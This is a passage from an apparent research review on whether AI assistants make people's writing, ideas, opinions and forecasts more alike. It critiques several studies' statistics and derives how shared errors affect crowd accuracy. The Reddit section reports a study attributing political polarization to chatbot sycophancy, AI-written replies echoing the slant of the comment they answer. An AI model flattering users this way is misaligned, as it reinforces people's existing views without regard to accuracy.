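Researchers usually don't know who used AI. They estimate it with detection software, or treat everyone as exposed from ChatGPT's release date. But people adopted ChatGPT gradually. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) tracked em dashes, which chatbots use heavily, as a sign of AI use in medical preprints. About 4% of papers showed this sign for most of 2023. The share doubled in 2024 and reached 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025. If other writing followed a similar course, ChatGPT's effect should appear mainly as a gradual change in slope, and a sudden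 break in December 2022 is more likely to have another cause.

Publication adds a further delay. Papers for the 2024 edition of the conference that Kosch and colleagues studied were due in September 2023, so it was the first edition whose authors could have used ChatGPT. But the papers' words had started getting longer in 2021 or 2022, so comparing only the averages before and after 2024 would have wrongly attributed the start of this change to AI.

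The starting year of the series matters for the same reason. With data from 2019 onward, Liu's estimate for conservative users was 0.13 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. With data from 2021 onward, it was 0.61 and statistically significant.

### Style in stories, news and abstracts

Sourati and colleagues studied writing style in more than 880,000 texts (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026). About 778,000 of the texts form three monthly series that start in January 2018: 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum, 379,583 local news articles from the website Patch, and 80,238 computer-science abstracts.

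Sourati and colleagues scored each text on five features of complexity, including how often it repeats words and how far apart grammatically linked words are. For each month, they calculated the variance of each feature across that month's texts and averaged the five variances. A fall in this average means that texts have become more alike in complexity, though they may still be about different things.

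| | Stories | Local news | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in variance before ChatGPT | No clear trend | Rising slightly | Falling |
| Sudden change at the release | None (p = 0.10) | Fall (p < 0.001) | None (p = 0.70) |
| Change in trend afterward | Downward (p < 0.001) | Downward (p = 0.049) | Downward (p < 0.001) |
| Earlier AI use predicts later variance | Yes (p = 0.002) | No (p = 0.11) | Yes (p = 0.04) |

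The trend shifted downward in all three series, and the existing decline among abstracts became almost three times as steep. One would expect this gradual change from a tool that people took up over several years. Only the news articles show the sharp drop at the release that the paper's discussion and Scimex's press summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), report. In those articles, the amount of AI use did not predict the variance, and the series ends in November 2023, after just one year of ChatGPT.

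The last row of the table comes from a *Granger causality test*, which checks whether past AI use and past variance together predict this month's variance better than past variance alone. Sourati and colleagues estimated AI use with a detector that flags predictable text and may miss text that people and AI wrote together. A positive result shows that one series tends to move before the other, but a third factor could still drive both. For stories, the test used the previous 20 months to make each prediction, which is a lot for a series of only 83 months.

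Text length is another possible cause, because several of the five features depend on it and the model doesn't control for it. In Liu's Reddit data, the monthly spread of one of these features, word entropy, correlated with the spread of comment lengths at 0.96 and 0.98. Stories could therefore seem to converge in complexity just because their lengths had become more similar.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarizes the study as showing that writing styles are becoming more similar "without changing the overall meaning". The evidence about meaning comes only from the experiment in which models polished existing texts. The monthly records don't measure whether people's ideas stayed as varied as before. In that experiment, software trained to guess authors' age, politics or personality did worse on the rewritten texts, and it more often mistook Republicans for Democrats. The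 rewriting therefore seems to have pushed texts toward a particular profile as well as reducing their variety.

Kosch and colleagues consider the conference papers they studied evidence against homogenization, because the papers' vocabulary became more varied. Adjusted for length, variety was 18.9% higher in the editions from 2024 to 2026 than in the three before them. But each paper can use a richer vocabulary while the papers become more like one another. Sourati and colleagues found a similar pattern in their complexity features, whose average rose as their variance fell.

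A better test is to count the phrases that different papers share. Between 2009 and 2020, an average of 0.39% of four-word phrases appeared in at least two of the sampled papers. The share was higher from 2021 to 2025, at between 0.42% and 0.45%, then returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began before any author could have used ChatGPT and ended when AI use was probably most common, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have caused it.

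AI may still have affected these papers in other ways. Twelve of 14 measures of style changed more between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 than between any other consecutive three-year periods in the conference's history. Kosch and colleagues conclude that AI accelerated an existing drift toward denser prose.

### Words and ideas in admissions essays

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues studied the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants, measuring words and ideas separately. They tested preregistered hypotheses in four natural experiments that compared essays from before and after ChatGPT's release. An earlier version of the paper, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, reports that the applicants were applying to four American universities.

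After ChatGPT's release, the words in the essays became more varied. But the sentences within each essay became more alike in meaning, and so did whole essays by different applicants. For example, an applicant might call the same quality "grit", "tenacity" and "resolve" in three sentences that make one point, and thousands of others might write about that quality too. A study that measured only vocabulary would have found growing diversity.

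Readers were misled in the same way. They rated the later essays as more creative, which Moon and colleagues attribute to the more varied vocabulary. The effect persisted even when people or AI systems judged many essays together and could have noticed the repeated ideas. This is a reason to be cautious about using readers' overall impressions to check automatic measures of diversity.

The main rival explanation is the US Supreme Court's June 2023 ruling against considering race in university admissions. According to Scholastic Upfront's *Should A.I. Write Your College Essays?*, some institutions then hoped to rely more on essay questions about applicants' upbringing, identities and communities. Most students who applied after ChatGPT's release also applied after the ruling, and if more of them wrote about the same subjects, their essays would become more alike even without AI.

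Moon and colleagues found the strongest trends among minoritized applicants, who may also have had the most reason to change their essays after the ruling. Greater AI use among these applicants could also explain the difference. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) points out that students with little access to tutors and essay coaches may use language models instead. One could test the two explanations at public universities in California, where the ruling should have changed less because state law had banned racial preferences since the 1990s.

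Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, in which AI use produced the same combination of more varied words and less varied ideas. Some participants had been applicants in the main study. The experiments make it much more plausible that AI caused at least part of the change, but they can't show how much, since that depends on how many applicants used AI and how they used it. *Impersonal Statements*, the first version of the study, found the same pattern in a larger sample of 83,160 applicants.

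### Political comments on Reddit

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) report that liberals and conservatives moved further apart after ChatGPT's release (*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*). They analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare the three months before and after the release with the same months a year earlier.

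Wang and colleagues scored the political slant of each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by looking for phrases that the two parties used in Congress in 2021. Republicans, for instance, prefer "death tax" to "estate tax". They classified each commenter as liberal, neutral or conservative based on that person's comments between June 1 and December 1, 2021.

According to the January 2026 version of the paper, ChatGPT moved liberal-leaning authors by −0.0030 and conservative-leaning authors by +0.0026. Wang and colleagues calculate that a shift of this size would put a median comment among the most extreme 30% on its side. They attribute the shifts to sycophancy. Replies that their software classified as AI-written tended to echo the slant of the comment they answered, which would reinforce views in exchanges between people on the same side.

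Adding up the coefficients in the paper's main table gives a different result. The table below shows how much each group's average slant has changed since autumn 2021.

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| September–November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| December 2022–February 2023 | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

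After ChatGPT's release, liberals moved by −0.0001 and conservatives by −0.0003, so the gap between them hardly changed and may have shrunk slightly. In the control year, both groups moved toward the centre. The estimated polarization comes from assuming that they would have done so again without ChatGPT.

The commenters may have moved toward the centre that winter only because Wang and colleagues used comments from autumn 2021 to help classify them as liberal or conservative. Someone who happened to use a few conservative phrases that autumn would be placed in the conservative group, then look more moderate in winter when she wrote as she normally did. By autumn 2022 the commenters had already returned to their usual slant, so the classification could not produce the same shift again.

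This is *regression to the mean*, which also arises in experiments when people's first answers are extreme partly by chance. It fits two other findings. The classification period ended on December 1, almost the same calendar date as ChatGPT's release, so the shift would appear as a sharp break then. In the weekly data, Wang and colleagues found polarization immediately after the release and almost no trend before it. Regression to the mean should also be stronger for people who wrote few comments, because their averages are less reliable, and the estimated effect was about four times as large among less active authors as among active ones.

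Another explanation for the second finding, from Wang and colleagues, is that less active authors used ChatGPT more. Their comments became longer and more AI-like *relative to the control year*. But in the months after ChatGPT's release, less active liberals' comments did not get longer, and the detection software rated them slightly more likely to be human.

In the abstract of the August 2026 version, Wang and colleagues write that several tests make the midterm elections or a general trend on the platform unlikely explanations. In the January version, they tested dates three weeks, six months and a year before ChatGPT's release and found no polarization. These tests don't rule out regression to the mean, which would make authors seem to converge in winter 2021, so a test for earlier polarization would not detect it. A better check would classify authors only by their comments from June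 to August 2021, before either year's comparison began.

The study also found that comments became less hostile. Unlike the change in polarization, this one occurred in the months after the release. But hostility fell by about as much among active authors as among less active ones, who supposedly used ChatGPT more. People may have calmed down after the midterm elections, which the control year did not have.

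### Forecasts on Metaculus

On the website Metaculus, people estimate the probability of future events, and the site combines their estimates into a community forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether these forecasts moved toward the answers of language models after ChatGPT's release. It compared the last community forecast before November 1, 2022, with the first after February 1, 2023, for each of 179 yes-or-no questions that were open both before and after the release.

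Spiro later put the same questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The community forecasts had tended to move toward these models' answers (r = 0.20, p = 0.007). But a crowd that learns from the news will move toward the truth, and a good model's answer usually lies in the same direction. Spiro therefore separated the two influences with a regression:

shift = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (models' answer − earlier forecast)

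The outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The estimates were −0.015 for β₀, 0.061 for β₁ and 0.023 for β₂. Suppose the community forecast was 40%, the models' answer was 70%, and the event happened. The regression predicts that the forecast rises 3.7 percentage points toward the truth and 0.7 points toward the models' answer, and falls 1.5 points regardless of either, to about 43%.

Movement toward the truth was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but additional movement toward the models' answers was not (p = 0.36). Spiro concludes that movement toward the truth explains the shift. The 95% interval for β₂, from −0.027 to 0.073, is consistent with no influence from the models, but also with the crowd having moved 7% of the way to the models' answers.

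The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. For an 80% chance, the effect would have had to be 0.063. Detecting the estimated effect that reliably would take about 1,300 questions, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Spiro's suggestion that about 500 would be enough seems to be a mistake.

Even with more questions, the study would have a problem because its models date from 2024, and nobody could have consulted them in February 2023. If the chatbots of that time gave different answers, the study measured the distance to the wrong answers. The newer models' training data may also include the outcomes of some events. Spiro flagged 27% of a larger set of 568 questions because all three models were both correct and almost certain. When the training data includes the outcome, a shift in people's judgments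 toward the model's answer is almost impossible to distinguish from a shift toward the correct one.

Spiro also found no change in the variance of the community forecasts (p = 0.94), but this is the variance from one question to another. If forecasters whose answers to a question had ranged from 20% to 60% all came to agree on 40%, the community forecast would stay at 40% and the test would not detect the change. The study therefore tests whether the crowd moved toward AI, but not whether forecasters' answers became more alike.

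In another analysis, Spiro compared the average errors of people and models on five topics. Before ChatGPT, people tended to err on the same topics and in the same direction as the models later did (r = 0.87), perhaps because the models learned from human writing. After its release, the correlation was −0.28, but with so few topics, chance could easily explain the change (p = 0.92).

### How the records compare with the experiments

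| Outcome | Experiments | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Usually more alike with AI | Complexity more alike in three large collections, but no lasting rise in shared phrases at one conference |
| Ideas | Slightly more alike in most studies | More alike in admissions essays, but not clearly in programmers' methods |
| Opinions | Closer on economic decisions, but not on political proposals | No clear convergence after ChatGPT |
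| Forecasts and similar judgments | Clinicians and bankers moved toward the AI's answers | No detectable movement toward the models' answers |

The evidence from experiments and records is most consistent for ideas. In Jo and Raghavan's experiment, AI reduced variety more clearly in the meaning of stories than in their wording. Admissions essays show a similar pattern. Because applicants have reason to stand out, this weakens the objection that ideas converge only when writers have little reason to do so.

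The programs on Kaggle changed in the opposite way, becoming more alike in wording but not clearly in method. Burtch's explanation is that people converge on the choices they delegate. That could account for the difference, because an applicant who asks a chatbot for a draft may accept its theme as well as its words.

The evidence on political opinions conflicts less than the claim of polarization on Reddit suggests. The experiment on policy proposals found no convergence with ordinary assistants, and the comments on r/politics show none either. In the two forums Liu studied, the distance between the camps shrank before ChatGPT and stayed flat or grew slightly afterward. The experiment on economic decisions did find convergence, but its participants discussed the exact question with a chatbot just before deciding. Reddit users may use a chatbot only to polish views they already hold, and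 their word choice is an imperfect guide to their opinions.

Unequal exposure could explain much of the difference in effects. In an experiment, everyone in the assistant arm has access, and most of them use it. If 10% of the writers on a forum use an assistant, only 1% of pairs are two users. If the assistant makes only those pairs more alike, average similarity on the forum rises by a hundredth of the effect among users. At 25% use, it rises by a sixteenth of that effect. A study that ends in February 2023 could therefore miss an effect that becomes visible two years later.

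The forecasters on Metaculus also had less reason to follow AI than many experimental participants. Spiro measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between a forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. The community scored 0.084, better than the best of the three models, which scored 0.161. The bankers, by contrast, saw the AI's rating of every loan they assessed. A fairer test of convergence on Metaculus would compare individual forecasts on the same question and include questions that opened after chatbots became widely used.

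## Would using different assistants keep people's judgments apart?

Using different assistants would probably keep people's judgments apart, provided the assistants suggest different things. In two experiments, people whose AI help came from several personas or models produced work about as varied as that of people without AI. But neither experiment measured the effect of sharing an assistant, because neither compared people who all used one assistant with people who each used a different one. Using different brands may also help less than expected, because leading models often give the same answers, even when those answers are wrong.

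### Ten personas instead of one

In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman tested whether the stories in Doshi and Hauser's study had converged because GPT-4 gave every writer much the same idea. They first ran one of the original prompts 30 times. It asked for a three-sentence summary of a story about an adventure on another planet, and the resulting plots had an average similarity of 91.0 on a 100-point scale.

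Wan and Kalman then had a language model invent ten personas with different cultures, interests and ways of thinking, and had GPT-4o write 30 plots as each one. The average similarity was 87.4 between plots by the same persona and 82.9 between plots by different personas. The most distinctive persona was Carlos from the Caribbean, a comedy lover whose characters use balloon animals to communicate with aliens. The least distinctive was Elena from North America, perhaps because backgrounds like hers dominate the model's training data.

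Next, 100 people in the UK repeated Doshi and Hauser's writing task, but those who could request plots got random ones from the 300. Wan and Kalman dropped three people from the group without AI who admitted to using it, which left 97 stories.

| Change in similarity to the group's other stories | Doshi and Hauser (same prompt for everyone) | Wan and Kalman (ten personas) |
|---|---|---|
| One idea | +0.87 | −0.49 |
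| Up to five ideas | +0.72 | −0.36 |

Neither change in the last column is statistically significant. When Wan and Kalman analysed pairs of stories instead, those written with access to one plot were significantly *more* varied than unaided ones (p = 0.019). The difference was not significant in a more cautious test that used a single score for each story (p = 0.064).

The experiment had only a 55% chance of detecting effects of the size it found, so it can't establish that personas increase variety. It gives stronger evidence on whether the narrowing disappeared. The 95% interval for one idea runs from about −1.4 to +0.4, which excludes the increase of 0.87 that Doshi and Hauser found. The difference between the two experiments is also unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01).

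Other differences between the experiments could still explain the result. Wan and Kalman used a newer model and different writers, and their unaided stories were already slightly more alike than Doshi and Hauser's (90.6 versus 90.0). They could have settled this by giving a fourth group the 30 near-identical plots they had already generated from the original prompt. They also didn't have readers rate the stories, so we don't know whether varied plots improve stories as much as uniform ones did.

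All ten personas ran on the same model, so the variety came from their instructions rather than from using different models. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for ideas a model generated without human writers. Ideas from 99 separate sessions with one model were less varied than ideas from 99 people, but giving each session its own persona raised the variety to about the human level.

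*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* reports that, without such instructions, product ideas became much less varied when each came from a separate session. Most people use an assistant this way, since they can't see what it has already suggested to others. Ideas also became much more alike when a model repeatedly rewrote them to make them bolder.

### One assistant or a pair

Kumar and colleagues tested whether two assistants preserve more variety than one. Each participant had five minutes to write an argumentative essay, on a question such as what students should learn at school, and five to write a creative one. Some wrote without AI, some had one assistant that gave short feedback, and some had two assistants with separate roles. On creative essays, for example, one commented on imagination and voice and the other on structure.

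A language model then reduced every essay to three to five key points, and Kumar and colleagues compared the points' embeddings. The average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Using one assistant made ideas significantly more alike than using none (p = 0.033), but using two had no detectable effect. The difference between one and two assistants was not quite significant (p = 0.065). Essays in both AI conditions scored higher for quality than essays written without AI.

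Writers with two assistants converged less than writers with one, but the way Kumar and colleagues assigned the models means this isn't evidence for using different assistants. They randomly gave each writer in the one-assistant arm either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, so two writers had about an even chance of sharing a model. Everyone in the two-assistant arm had both models, so those writers should have converged more if sharing a model were the main cause of convergence.

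The separate roles may be the reason, since they drew attention to different aspects of an essay. Two streams of comments may also have distracted people, who then relied on their own ideas. Writers with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused more often and found the help less useful. Giving one model both roles, or both models the same role, would help separate these explanations.

The groups may also have differed for reasons unrelated to the assistants. The published test statistics imply that the analysis included about 122 people without AI, 66 with one assistant and 59 with two. Unless Kumar and colleagues deliberately assigned fewer people to the assistant groups, the exclusion rules removed far more people from those groups, which could have undone the randomization.

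Comparing writers within the one-assistant arm would be a cleaner test of sharing an assistant. But with 66 people, two models and three prompts for each type of essay, only about 11 writers had the same model and prompt. That is probably too few to detect an effect, given that the whole increase in similarity was only 0.013.

### Asking several AIs at once

Consulting several assistants may protect a person from one model's mistakes, but if everyone does it, the advice people get becomes more alike again. In the border example, the standard deviation of people's answers was 228 kilometres when they all moved halfway toward the same assistant's answer, and 249 when each moved halfway toward a different assistant's. If each person instead moves halfway toward the average of three randomly chosen assistants, the standard deviation is about 235, so two thirds of the variety preserved by using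 different assistants is lost. If everyone uses the average of the same five brands, none of that variety remains.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how people use panels of AI advisers. In their main experiment, 260 Japanese-speaking crowdworkers each made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. For each prediction, they answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The advisers were decision trees, a simple kind of statistical model, each correct in exactly 70% of cases. GPT-4o put their reasons into words.

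With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Larger panels didn't make people feel more pressure either. Pressure ratings averaged between 1.1 and 1.6 in every group, on a scale from 0 to 6. But people's behavior depended strongly on whether the advisers agreed.

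| Panels of three AIs | All three agreed | One disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| **Switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing** | | |
| Income | 84% | 44% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% |
| **Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong** | | |
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

So when a unanimous panel is wrong, many people are likely to make the same mistake. A single dissenter in a panel of five also made people less likely to switch their answers on the reoffending and dating questions, though not clearly on the income questions. When the panel split three to two, people's answers were no more accurate after the advice than before it. But Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign agreement at random. Advisers agree more often on easy cases, where they are usually right, so following a unanimous panel was often sensible.

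They report how often people followed the advisers but not how often people agreed with one another. Agreement could be calculated from their data, and because each participant got a random selection from 30 to 36 decision trees, it could also be compared across pairs of people. Among people with a single adviser, comparing how often pairs agreed when their advisers gave the same answer on a case and when they gave different answers would come close to measuring the sharing effect.

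In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss a factual question and a question of values with three AI agents in a group chat. They randomly varied whether all three agents opposed the participant, only one did, or the opposition grew from one to three during the chat. On the factual questions, participants' opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and least when only one did. On questions of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

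All three agents ran on GPT-4o, so their agreement was poor evidence that they were right. Some participants suspected coordinated pressure and kept their original view. The opposing agents argued against whatever the participant believed, so the experiment can't show whether people with different views would move closer together.

A second AI can also weaken the influence of a shared one. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), forecasters who saw only a company's AI gave its recommendation a weight of 0.65 and their own first forecast 0.35. When they also saw a personal AI's recommendation, they gave the company's AI 0.37, the personal AI 0.28 and their own forecast 0.35. Adding the personal AI therefore reduced the weight people gave the company's AI but not the weight they gave their own forecast. Colleagues who shared the company's AI would probably differ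 more in their forecasts if their personal AIs disagreed, but the second opinion would add no variety if those AIs all gave the same answer.

Some disagreement among advisers is normal even when they work well. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers disagree with the rest in 61% of cases. In their simulations, advisers with correlated errors split less often but were all wrong together more often. Agreement between brands is therefore better evidence that an answer is right when the brands are more independent.

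### Are different brands different sources?

Different brands of assistant are only partly independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests, and that more accurate models do so more often. In an extreme case, two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Spiro found an error correlation of 0.77 among three leading models' forecasts.

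Models also shared errors in more recent tests. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but hardly reduced how often both accepted the same false claim. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently gave some of the same wrong answers to difficult science questions, though only 46 questions could be used for the comparison.

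Even so, people who switch brands will often get a different answer. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), pairs of models that each scored above 60% gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions on a broad knowledge test and 17–32% on a harder science test. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compared five assistants on 500 everyday calculations. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer patterns correlated at only about 0.38 to 0.54 with those of most of the others.

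These findings are compatible. Suppose two models each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 65, only one is right on 20, and both are wrong on 15, including 10 where they choose the same wrong answer. They disagree on 25 questions, so giving people different models would preserve some variety. But if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about six questions, and they would rarely choose the same wrong answer. Using different models would therefore help less than consulting independent sources.

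The agreement is harder to measure for open-ended requests, as the dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* shows. Rewarding originality may not overcome it if people leave the choice to the assistant. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play games that rewarded players for choosing either the same action or different ones. The models' choices were already very similar without any reward, and the models were worse than people at keeping their choices different when this was rewarded.

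### What users bring to the conversation

Assistants may also give people different answers because people tell them different things. Ghods, Liu and colleagues make the boldest claim of this kind in *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, a class project. They had four language models write stories from short Reddit prompts and compared these with up to ten human stories per prompt. The models' stories were more alike than the human ones. But when the models continued 100 human stories from the halfway point, their text was as varied as the human endings on the main measures of meaning. Giving the models only the first 30% of each story made little difference.

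Ghods and colleagues suggest that models have a "cold-start problem", in which they repeat the same few ideas when given little context. The comparison can't establish this, because the range of subjects changed along with the amount of context. The short prompts produced several stories on the same subject, whereas each continuation belonged to a different story. Texts about 100 different subjects will look varied whoever writes them, so a similarity score may miss any sameness that the models add. Ghods and colleagues write that the results reveal more about flaws in the measures than about homogenization.

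Even with the added context, the models' stories were still similar in tone. They tended to be cheerful in both tests, while about 30% of the human stories were negative.

The idea that variety depends on the user nevertheless fits other evidence. In the experiment with chains of writers, stories that an AI wrote from human plans were more varied than stories it planned itself. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* likewise found that a model's product ideas were more varied when people chose the problems to solve. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that metaphors by people writing in a second language were more varied than those by native speakers. Second-language writers who had AI help kept this advantage only when they still came up with the ideas themselves.

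A group may therefore preserve more variety if its members think of their own ideas before consulting one shared assistant than if they each ask a different brand of assistant the same question. None of these experiments compared the two approaches directly.

### Chatbots compared with a web search

Most people without an assistant can still search the web. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared how varied the claims are in language models' responses and in web search results. The researchers gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million factual claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated the effective number of different claims per topic. They did the same with up to 40 pages from a Google search for each topic.

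Every model was less varied than the search results. The most varied model, GPT-5, had an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the search, so the search was 18.7% more varied. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), incorrectly reports that GPT-5 was 18.7% *less* varied than Google; the correct figure is 15.7%. The true gap may be larger, because the method probably underestimates the variety of the search results.

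The average model had a much lower effective number than GPT-5, about 940. Letting models use search results raised it to about 1,600. Newer models were also more varied than older ones in most families, so experiments with models from 2023 may overstate how much today's assistants narrow the information people get.

These figures describe what is available, but hardly anyone reads 40 pages about a topic. If most people open only the first two or three results, a group of searchers could get less varied information than a group of chatbot users who word their questions differently. The study also didn't test whether anyone's judgment changed.

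Wright and colleagues' results suggest that searching the web would cause less convergence than using an assistant, but only if people read widely. If an experiment's control group searches the web, experimenters should therefore let people search as they normally would and record which pages they open. The assistant should also be able to search the web if people's everyday assistants can, since otherwise the experiment may exaggerate the difference between the groups.

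Wright and colleagues measured each model separately, so their results don't show how much variety people would gain by using different ones. Their data could show this if one pooled equal numbers of claims from several models and checked whether the effective number is higher than for the same total number of claims from one model. If it is hardly higher, giving people different models would do little to vary the information they receive.

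## When does agreement make a group more accurate, and when less?

Agreement makes a group's combined answer more accurate if it reduces the error that members have in common. If it instead replaces their separate errors, which partly cancel out in an average, with a shared error, the combined answer can get worse. This can happen even when a shared assistant improves every user's own answer. The same reasoning applies to any question with a correct numerical answer, such as a forecast or the length of a border.

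### What a crowd's error consists of

Call people's answers x₁ to xₙ, their average x̄ and the true value θ. Each person's error has two parts, her distance from the group's average and the average's distance from the truth:

xᵢ − θ = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − θ)

Now square both sides and average over the group. The product of the two parts drops out, because distances from an average add up to zero. This leaves

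average individual squared error = variance + squared error of the average

or, rearranged,

squared error of the average = average individual squared error − variance

Researchers call this the *diversity prediction theorem*. Becker (2018) points out in a dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, that it holds for any set of answers, even if people have influenced one another. The table applies it to the ten guesses about the border between Switzerland and Italy.

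| Square kilometres | Alone | Assistant answers 500 | Assistant answers 734 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual squared error | 208,656 | 69,831 | 52,164 |
| Variance | 207,500 | 51,875 | 51,875 |
| Squared error of the average | 1,156 | 17,956 | 289 |

Despite the minus sign, more variance helps only if individual error stays the same, and usually it doesn't. If all ten people moved twice as far from their average, the variance would rise by 622,500, and so would the average individual squared error. The average guess would still be 700 kilometres, so the crowd would be no more accurate. A fall in variance also doesn't show whether the crowd has improved. The last two columns have the same variance, but the average guess is off by 134 kilometres in one and 17 in the other.

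Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, subtract the identity before people influence one another from the identity afterward:

change in individual error = change in crowd error + change in variance

Whenever variance falls, individuals therefore gain more accuracy on average than the crowd does, or lose less. With the assistant that answered 500, the crowd's squared error rose by 16,800, but the variance fell by 155,625, so the average individual squared error fell by 138,825.

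Pilgrim and Becker checked this against 2,236 trials from six earlier papers. In each trial, a group answered a question before and after communicating. Variance fell in 90% of the trials. Even in groups whose average answer became less accurate, people who revised their answers usually had a better than even chance of improving. The exception was groups in which everyone saw one central person's answers, where the chances were about even. People who report that advice made them more accurate may therefore be right even if it made their group's average answer worse.

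### Shared and private errors

To predict how a crowd will do over many questions, we also need to know how far people's errors go together. Suppose that each person's errors average out to zero over many questions and have a standard deviation of σ, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of *n* errors is nσ² from the people themselves plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives

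error variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of *m* independent people would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of independent judgments:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the crowd grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, even a million people are worth no more than ten independent ones.

In this example, 100 people estimate quantities alone, then with a shared assistant, then with a better one. The errors in the first and last rows are square roots of the error variances, so they are in the same units as the estimates.

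| | Alone | Shared assistant | Better shared assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual error (σ) | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Error correlation (ρ) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Typical spread of answers to one question | 19.0 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| Effective number of judgments | 9.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Crowd error | 6.6 | 9.3 | 6.2 |

The first assistant cuts each person's error by 40% but raises the crowd's error by about as much. With the better assistant, people's answers converge even further, yet the crowd is slightly more accurate than it was without help. An experimenter who recorded only the spread of answers would see convergence in both cases and could not tell which assistant made the crowd more accurate.

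Writing the error variance of the average in another way shows what makes the difference:

error variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n

The first term is the error everyone shares, which a larger crowd doesn't reduce. The second is private error, which shrinks as the crowd grows. Convergence therefore helps a large crowd if it lowers ρσ², which is 40 when people work alone, 86.4 with the first assistant and 38.4 with the better one. If the correlation stays at 0.6, an assistant has to bring individual error below about 8.5 to make this crowd more accurate. An assistant that leaves individual error at 12 would also help if the correlation stayed below about 0.3, which people might achieve by using different assistants.

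Group size matters too. Even the first assistant lowers the crowd's error in groups of six or fewer, because so few people can't average away much of their private error, but it raises the crowd's error in larger groups. A panel of three doctors could benefit from an assistant that would make a forecasting site with hundreds of users less accurate. If nobody combines the answers, as when each patient sees one doctor, the assistant helps on average by cutting individual error from 20 to 12, though more patients will suffer from the same mistake at once.

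The example leaves out constant bias. If an assistant pushes everyone's estimates too high by 5 on every question, the crowd's squared error rises by another 25, whatever the size of the crowd.

Researchers need many questions with known answers to estimate ρ, the correlation between errors, because on any one question a shared error shifts all the answers together without changing their spread. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors and distinguishes it from "mere spread among the estimates".

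Errors can be much more correlated when the crowd consists of copies of one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 models estimate hard-to-know quantities and answer each question about 350 times. Two answers from the same model typically had an error correlation of 0.906, so 30 of them were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers. Between different models the correlation was 0.591, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. When copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but their shared error hardly changed.

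These models were small and bad at the questions they answered, and no people took part. People who consult the same assistant also have their own knowledge, so their errors should be less correlated than the errors of copies of that assistant.

### When people see one another's answers

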